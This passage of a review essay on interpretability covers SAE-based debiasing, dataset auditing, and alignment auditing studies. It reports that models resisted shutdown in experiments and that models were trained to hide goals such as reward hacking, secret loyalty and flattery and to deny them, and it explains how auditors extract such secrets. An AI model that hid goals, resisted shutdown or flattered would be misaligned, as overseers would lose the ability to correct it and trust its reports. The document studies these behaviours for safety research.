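| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who had no warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt more than rejection. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV rejected it. Even a one-point difference deserves some caution, because participants who were warned but had no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

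TCAV tests only for concepts that the user thinks to define, so it can confirm a suspected problem but is unlikely to reveal one the user hasn't considered. Heat maps don't require the user to define concepts, but in separate measurements they often highlighted the planted tag even in models that didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods can reveal reliance on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows which cue to look for.

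### A profession classifier that relied on gender

An SAE might fill this gap, because it supplies a list of concepts that nobody had to define in advance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used one to repair a classifier with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training label right by learning either profession or gender. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

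They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the test set it was right about the profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They then applied SHIFT:

1. They estimated how much the classifier relied on each latent.
2. A person read about the most important latents and judged which were irrelevant to the profession.
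3. They set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model ran.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data, with those latents still at zero.

For the first step, the exact method would be to set each latent to zero in turn and record how much the classifier's loss rises, but this is too slow for a large dictionary. They used an approximation instead:

rise in loss ≈ −(latent's value) × (slope of the loss with respect to the latent)

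If a latent has the value 2 and the slope of the loss with respect to it is −0.3, removing the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier was relying on it. The slope can change as the latent shrinks, so it was measured at ten points between the latent's value and zero.

This left 67 latents. For each one, the person looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was turned off. The person judged 55 latents irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table shows accuracy on the test set. An accuracy of 50% for gender would mean that the classifier ignored gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

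| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by how closely it matches a set of concepts, also needed no such examples but did less well. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons too, but almost none were readable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, an advantage SHIFT did not have, the result was much worse than SHIFT.

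None of these comparisons included the obvious simple method of deleting the gendered words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that, after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were removed from the biased training data, a linear probe on the model's layer 1 reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. A probe on layer 4, the layer SHIFT had used, reached only 86.5%. With a different model, a probe on the word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words before the first layer) reached 92.7%.

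The post also examined which latents accounted for SHIFT's improvement. Removing only the 10 irrelevant latents at the embedding stage gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%. So SHIFT could get most of its improvement on this task from latents that respond to individual words. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to be a good test of SHIFT. It mentions later studies of similar methods that had promising results on more complex datasets, but considers those settings artificial as well.

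A reply to the post accepted the criticism and pointed out that SHIFT may have worked only because it was roughly equivalent to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever deleting words fails. Testing this would require comparing both methods on other tasks. The reply also noted that one advantage of SHIFT is that reading the latents can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing what to delete.

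Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. Commenting on Smith and colleagues' post about their harmful-intent study, he said the impressive part was removing a known cue without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting words also does this, but only if the cue is in particular words. He is more interested in cases like a model that tells people what they already believe instead of its own best answer. The two behaviours may look identical in the training data, and there is no list of words to delete. Another commenter doubted that this would be a problem in practice if developers spent as much effort on collecting data as on interpretability. The profession classifier results don't settle this, because the balanced data was easy to collect and the cue was easy to delete.

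### Faults that latents revealed in datasets

Latents can also reveal problems in a dataset before anyone relies on a classifier trained on it. Researchers can choose latents as they would for a sparse probe, then read the latents' labels. Smith and colleagues did this with an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to represent question marks. When they checked, they found that the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed those differences.

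The researchers doubted that they would have noticed the questions if they had used only linear probes and had not read the data by hand. Because the fault was in the data, not the model, they suggested that engineers could use a smaller model with a public SAE to check data before training something based on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, an established dataset of English sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, yet its AUROC for predicting the labels was only 0.76. The researchers read sentences where the latent and the label didn't match, and found that many labelled grammatical were ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. That figure is uncertain, since native speakers disagreed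 with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

The researchers then trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the language models' judgments. All had about the same accuracy overall. On the sentences that seemed mislabeled, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did much better than a linear probe on the activations. The argument from inductive bias would predict this order.

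But the researchers later found that a linear probe could expose the bad labels too. Most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that the probe classified as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical. A probe also exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the tokens on which it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

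This simpler method needs no SAE, but it shows only the overall direction that separates the two classes. An SAE can show several patterns separately, and many latents already have labels on Neuronpedia, though the labels aren't always right. On a task about Italy, one latent had an AUROC of 0.989 and correctly responded to Italian subjects, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted the label would have suspected a fault that wasn't there. Marks adds that reading a probe's top texts is arguably interpretability too, so its success is mostly evidence for another interpretability method over SAEs.

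The comparisons of probe accuracy do not measure how much SAEs helped to find these faults. Smith and colleagues expect their linear probe would have done worse on unfamiliar prompts if they had not cleaned the data first, but they think they could plausibly have found the same patterns without an SAE, given more time.

### Exploring large collections of text

The person who applied SHIFT had only 67 latents to read, but a whole dictionary has too many for anyone to read, so a tool for exploring data has to choose which latents to show. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool for studying text classifiers. It ranks latents by how closely they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. For example, if a latent for sarcasm is active mostly on reviews that the classifier gets wrong, an engineer knows to check how the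 classifier handles sarcasm.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses SAE latents to study collections of text without any classifier. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and an SAE with 65,536 latents shows which concepts are active anywhere in it. This gives every document thousands of yes-or-no labels. The reader can be a different model from the one that wrote the documents.

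To compare two collections of documents, the researchers calculated the share of documents in each collection that activated each SAE latent, then subtracted one share from the other. They used this method to compare replies from xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. They also tried an alternative, in which a language model read the replies, proposed differences and then summarized or grouped them. A separate language model checked the differences each method proposed. The SAE method's differences were larger on average, and the alternative used two to eight times as many tokens.

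The researchers also looked for unexpected pairs of concepts within one collection, which is closer to the search for spurious correlations. They scored each pair of latents by

score = ln( p(both) / (p(first) × p(second)) ) / −ln p(both)

where p is the share of documents in which the latents are active. The score is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. If 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis and 10 are both, the score is ln(0.01 / 0.0002) / −ln(0.01), or about 0.85. The researchers kept pairs with high scores whose labels had little to do with each other, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

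In one test, 10 artificial texts with a planted correlation, such as Croatian with many emojis, were added to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents.

This is better evidence for SAEs than the earlier discoveries, because the researchers compared the method with an alternative and knew what it should find. However, the work on differences between collections uses language models to relabel latents and summarize the results, so it shows that an SAE can make a language model more useful, but not that it can replace one. The efficiency comparison counts tokens, so it leaves out the compute needed to train the SAE. In the search for correlations, someone still has to read many candidate pairs and decide which matter.

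Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. They found that maths prompts with a particular format were paired with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model had learned this connection, so prompts in that format triggered the phrase in its replies.

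## Whether looking inside a model helps to find hidden goals

Defenders of interpretability expect it to have an advantage in alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. An engineer who suspects a faulty dataset can read it, but an auditor who suspects a hidden goal may have no idea what the goal is, and asking the model may produce only a denial. Without labelled examples of the goal, the auditor can't train a probe for it. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can find backdoors, behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off, just by testing a model from the outside. They argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve.

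*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. White-box methods, which read or change the model's activations, might therefore find the secret even if the model never mentions it. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text.

Marks, who led the best-known test of auditing methods, attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases like the profession classifier, where researchers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it.

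### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. According to Anthropic's later *Natural language autoencoders*, which reuses the test, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. One hidden motivation drove all of these, so a team that noticed the chocolate still had to work out what it had in common with the other behaviours.

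The researchers planted the goal by training the model on invented documents about the behaviour it should adopt, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They also trained the model to conceal the goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend, and report that three of the four teams found it.

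Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers the game a good proxy task because it tests whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model. The team also lists extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries that SAEs are useful for. However, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline for the same job.

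Marks later explained why the success of semantic search made him think less of the SAE result. When a simple baseline does well, the task may have been easier than it seemed, and interpretability may beat other methods on fewer tasks than researchers had believed. He thought the lesson of the auditing game was almost entirely the second, because ordinary methods had turned out to be better at making sense of training data than his team had realized. Semantic search doesn't use the model's activations, so its success isn't a success for another interpretability method.

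A researcher who replied to Marks thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that need less access to the model and no expensive preparation. The researcher still considered interpretability worth pursuing because black-box techniques might stop being sufficient as models change.

Semantic search only helps someone who has the training data, and only if the data contains signs of the goal. A goal planted through documents about it is unusually easy to find this way. If a model developed a goal because training happened to reward it, the data might not mention the goal.

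Four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the challenge. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that succeeded at the challenge with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, it used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Since the agent had all three kinds of tool, its success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

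In 2026, Anthropic used the game to test natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on the work, gives a success rate of 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines, which implies a baseline rate of about 3%. That is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

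### Secrets that models keep

White-box methods, which look inside a model, are attractive because they can reveal information that the model doesn't write. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained models to play Taboo, in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers examined one of them with the logit lens, a technique that converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into word predictions, skipping the remaining layers. The probability of the secret word, "smile", peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

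Cywiński and colleagues then tested several methods on three kinds of model, each produced by a single round of fine-tuning. The first played Taboo. The second followed an instruction given in base64, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what it said. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

The Taboo and gender models learned their secrets from only a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on so little data can leave obvious traces of the secret in a model's activations, so Cywiński and colleagues added at least ten times as much unrelated chat. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft, and white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. The way researchers plant a secret can therefore determine whether interpretability seems to work.

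To search for a secret with an SAE, they ranked its latents by

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active. The second factor reduces the score of latents that are active almost everywhere. For example, a latent with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 1.4. One with an average of only 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 9.2. A small language model, the auditor, received either descriptions of the top latents or the tokens that best matched them, and guessed the secret.

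When the auditor saw ordinary conversations, output from white-box methods (the logit lens or the SAE) significantly raised its success rate in most settings. The same kind of output from the original model, before fine-tuning, didn't help except on the base64 task, which the original model could already partly do. Tokens worked better than descriptions of latents, which were often too broad to identify a specific secret.

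Black-box methods still did better than white-box methods. One of them, prefilling, means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Cywiński and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, since a model may have learned to keep its secret only when it speaks as the assistant. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the base64 and gender models. White-box methods probably did less well here because a model can refuse to answer without ever representing the secret.

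Nearly every method failed on direct questions to the Taboo model. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word in English, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person might extract the secrets through a long, ordinary conversation, so their results don't show that special methods are necessary.

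### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a wider range of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, or cheating on impossible programming tasks. They taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

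The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
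| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn or continuing raw text, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |

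The other white-box tools were the logit lens, SAEs, a steering vector that makes confession more likely, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. All did worse than the best black-box tools. Whether white-box tools beat chat alone depended on how the model was trained. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate barely changed. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

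The black-box tools also benefited from the way the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write similar documents when asked to continue raw text, and the tool that asks for such continuations succeeded more than 80% of the time on these models. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If future models hide their goals that well, this benchmark provides little support for either approach.

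SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With an SAE, the agent noticed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

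Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find this, but when the agent had the model write the user's turn, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. On the model that cheated at programming, SAE latents provided directly relevant evidence by pointing to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. Some of these failures are due to the agent, and a better investigator might do more with the same tools.

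### When a model's explanation can be trusted

A test of white-box tools can be misleading if the auditor could have found the answer by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and express it as a limit:

gain in accuracy from a white-box tool ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier decisions and its stated reasons. If the stated reasons fully determine the decision, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points.

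To vary the quality of the explanations, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow secret rules. In one scenario, a model decided whether to violate a policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. Each rule used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to give their true reason, some learned to give a convincing false one, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows its average accuracy in percent.

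| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them was the best method. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, using a refined version of SHIFT's slope calculation. SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule. SAE scores distinguished facts in the rule from other facts no better than chance. The SAE latents represented what the model was reading about rather than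 what it used to decide.

This is some of the best evidence that white-box access can help when a model's account of itself is false, but the advantage is small and partly due to the experiment's design. A program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples, without looking inside the model, reached 78.5% when explanations were false. That is practically the same as relevance patching, although the program was given the form of the rules in advance. The auditor also couldn't choose its own questions, whereas a real auditor could switch logging on and off and see whether the decision changed.

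*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that black-box auditing works largely because many models' outputs reveal what they are doing.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* studied shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers only had to read the model's reasoning and clarify one instruction. Unlike an auditor looking for a hidden goal, they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and they could test their explanation by changing a sentence.

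Other models are harder to explain this way. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. The strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown mattered, and models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their instructions there. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the strongest version of the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Confusion about priorities therefore can't fully explain Grok 4's resistance.

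A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought the study had missed the point. The commenter worried that a model may resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off, and that more capable models will notice many other harmful actions that help them reach their goals. Google DeepMind's finding is compatible with this worry, since Gemini was trying to finish its task. But the study is evidence against a general drive to survive as the cause of Gemini's resistance, because such a drive should not have vanished after one clear instruction.

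### Behaviours that nobody planted

In auditing games, researchers deliberately give models goals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose by themselves. Three of the four authors, including the supervisor, Marks, had helped to develop NLAs, so they did not expect the tools to fail.

An AI agent searched responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

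The researchers then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, an NLA or an SAE. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, no tool improved the predictions. Across all settings, the AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, always within the margin of error. The result was the same when two other companies' models made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

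The tools sometimes improved the agent's answers, but about as often they misled it or left out what it needed. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the prompt feature that caused it, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's output gave an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools do better in auditing games because fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour makes it represent concepts unrelated to the current prompt. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. For example, a Taboo model may represent "gold" in a conversation that never mentioned gold. In natural cases, the cause of a behaviour is usually in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place.

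This result is only indirect evidence about finding hidden goals. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect, and a goal that shapes thousands of responses may not depend on one phrase in one prompt. The researchers also had to exclude steering, because changing the activations would have been close to running the experiment. But the test is closer to real audits in one respect, because nobody had planted the behaviour.

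### Audits before release

Companies use interpretability tools most where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), used interpretability to look for thoughts the models had not expressed, including suspicion that they were being tested, reasoning about whoever would grade the answer, and negative emotions. Tests that look only at a model's replies would by definition miss these thoughts. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and in most cases it warned about how far to trust the tools.

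Anthropic used an NLA to look for signs of test awareness and found them in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Dubach reports a rate of 26% for transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming tests. The two rates should have been similar if the NLA had been inventing suspicions at random, so the difference suggests that it was picking up something real, though it might have been responding to the style of the programming tasks. Dubach also notes that the first training examples came from asking Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's thoughts, so the NLA's descriptions may sound more like an inner voice than the activations justify.

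Anthropic has also used NLAs to find causes of strange behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues briefly described this and three other published cases to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

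They conclude that thinking of an explanation is rarely the hard part, and that auditors need tools for telling which explanation is right. Their test may have made guessing too easy, because they already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. It also began after somebody had noticed the strange behaviour. They accept that scanning many transcripts for signs of trouble is a separate and valuable use of interpretability. Such scanning is closer to what an auditor does when looking for an unknown goal.

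## What success or failure at a task shows about an explanation

Auditors who look for a model's unexpressed thoughts usually can't check what they find, so they have to trust a tool because it did well on tasks with known answers. This is reasonable only if doing well on a task is evidence that the tool's explanations are true. But a task measures what people achieve with an explanation, and they can succeed with a false explanation or get no help from a true one.

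| | Helps with a task | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| True | Gemini resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted. One clear sentence stopped it. | A 12-node circuit closes strings in a small Python model. Nobody has a practical use for this fact. |
| False | "The model stores this fact in the layer we edited." The edit works, but so do edits to other layers. | "This latent represents living rooms." It responds to the English phrase and misses the French one. |

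"True" here means only that the claim has passed the tests researchers have tried so far. A claim can also be partly true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that carries it, from its content, what it stands for. The living-room latent was a real vehicle, since it detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, but its label misdescribed its content.

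### Useful but false

Critics of task-based evaluation can object that an interpretability tool might work well for steering or detection for years while its users believe something false about the model. Ptolemy's system of astronomy similarly put the Earth at the centre of the solar system, which was wrong, but it predicted the planets' positions fairly well, so astronomers had good reason to use it for more than a thousand years.

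Ptolemy's system failed on a different kind of question, the phases of Venus. It kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so from Earth the planet should only ever appear as a crescent or not at all. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. Astronomers had adjusted the system to fit the planets' positions but not their phases.

A similar problem can arise when researchers intervene on a neural network, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. To copy only what lies along one direction v, of length 1, they replace the activation h with

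h + (h′·v − h·v)v

where h′ is the activation from the other input. If the model then answers as it would for the other input, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the model keeps the relevant information.

Their toy network shows why this can be wrong. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose researchers patch from input 5 into input 1 along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch works because the difference in the first number moves the second away from 0, which never happens when the network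 runs normally.

Makelov and his co-authors found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer between them contributes almost nothing. The researchers searched that MLP layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model act as if the names had swapped positions. They did the same in the residual stream, through which the signal has to pass. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

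| What the researchers copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they had found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the signal. In the MLP layer, most of the effect comes from a part of the activation that can't affect the output by itself, and copying the whole layer helps the model slightly. The researchers even found a direction that worked after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

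In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things, which a good method should be able to find. They also applied the test of removing the ignored part to the third number of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejected a faithful direction. The output fell because the remaining direction is shorter than length 1. If researchers scale it back up to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. Either way, the test can't separate the two in the toy network.

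Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they usually see much higher figures in their own work. The figure is low partly because it counts only changed answers. The model normally prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and the patch cuts this to about 6 to 1, a large change that rarely flips the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with such an effect would together flip it reliably.

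They also admit that it is hard to define the "true" explanation of a model. The MLP layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction would upset that balance. They think this is unlikely, because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly and because, by their argument, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair. Their result with random weights supports this view, since training can't have put a signal there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an intervention can control a behaviour through a path the model doesn't normally use.

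The same mathematics helps to explain the puzzle about editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers matched ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction, and the two were very similar between layers 20 and 35. When they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores, the interventions almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that never held the fact, which would produce the pattern Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and his co-authors don't consider this a flaw in ROME as an editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

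### Explaining as knowing what would change

The philosopher of science James Woodward offers a partial answer to the objection that utility isn't understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes his view that causal relationships are best understood in terms of what would change under interventions on parts of a system. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm. Air pressure is part of the explanation, because different pressure would have led to different weather.

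On this view, some kinds of usefulness are part of explaining. Someone who knows why a model refuses a request should be able to say what would make it comply, and steering, editing and debugging all use this kind of knowledge. Detection is different because a probe can identify harmful intent from a direction in the activations that the model never uses. The many studies in which SAE probes performed worse than dense probes are therefore less direct tests of SAEs as explanations than the steering studies are.

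Advocates of task-based evaluation want more than Woodward's account justifies. If turning up a "baseball" latent makes a model write about baseball, the label has passed a causal test, even if a prompt produces better writing about baseball. Outperforming a baseline such as prompting is a reason to use a tool, but it isn't a requirement for an explanation.

The account also doesn't count an explanation as good just because one intervention succeeded. The claim that GPT-2's middle MLP layer carries the position signal predicts that copying the whole layer should change the model's preference, and this prediction was wrong. An explanation has to correctly predict the results of many different interventions, including ones its authors didn't have in mind when they found it. This is hard for a false explanation, just as Ptolemy's system could be made to fit the positions of Venus but not its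 phases.

Philosophers who write about interpretability disagree about whether a model has one correct explanation. Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop assuming that it does. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the most useful level depends on what they want to know. In interpretability, a larger SAE often splits one latent of a smaller SAE into several, and researchers tend to treat this as a defect because they expect a single correct list of concepts. Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention" in different kinds of research. This is close to the pragmatists' position, but it doesn't require the research to serve safety.

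Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a definite fact for an explanation to get right. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. The cross-layer transcoder that replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps was only behaviourally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognize explanations that help people predict a system through idealizations that may not correspond to anything in it, but they don't count these as mechanistic. Ptolemy's circles are a fair example.

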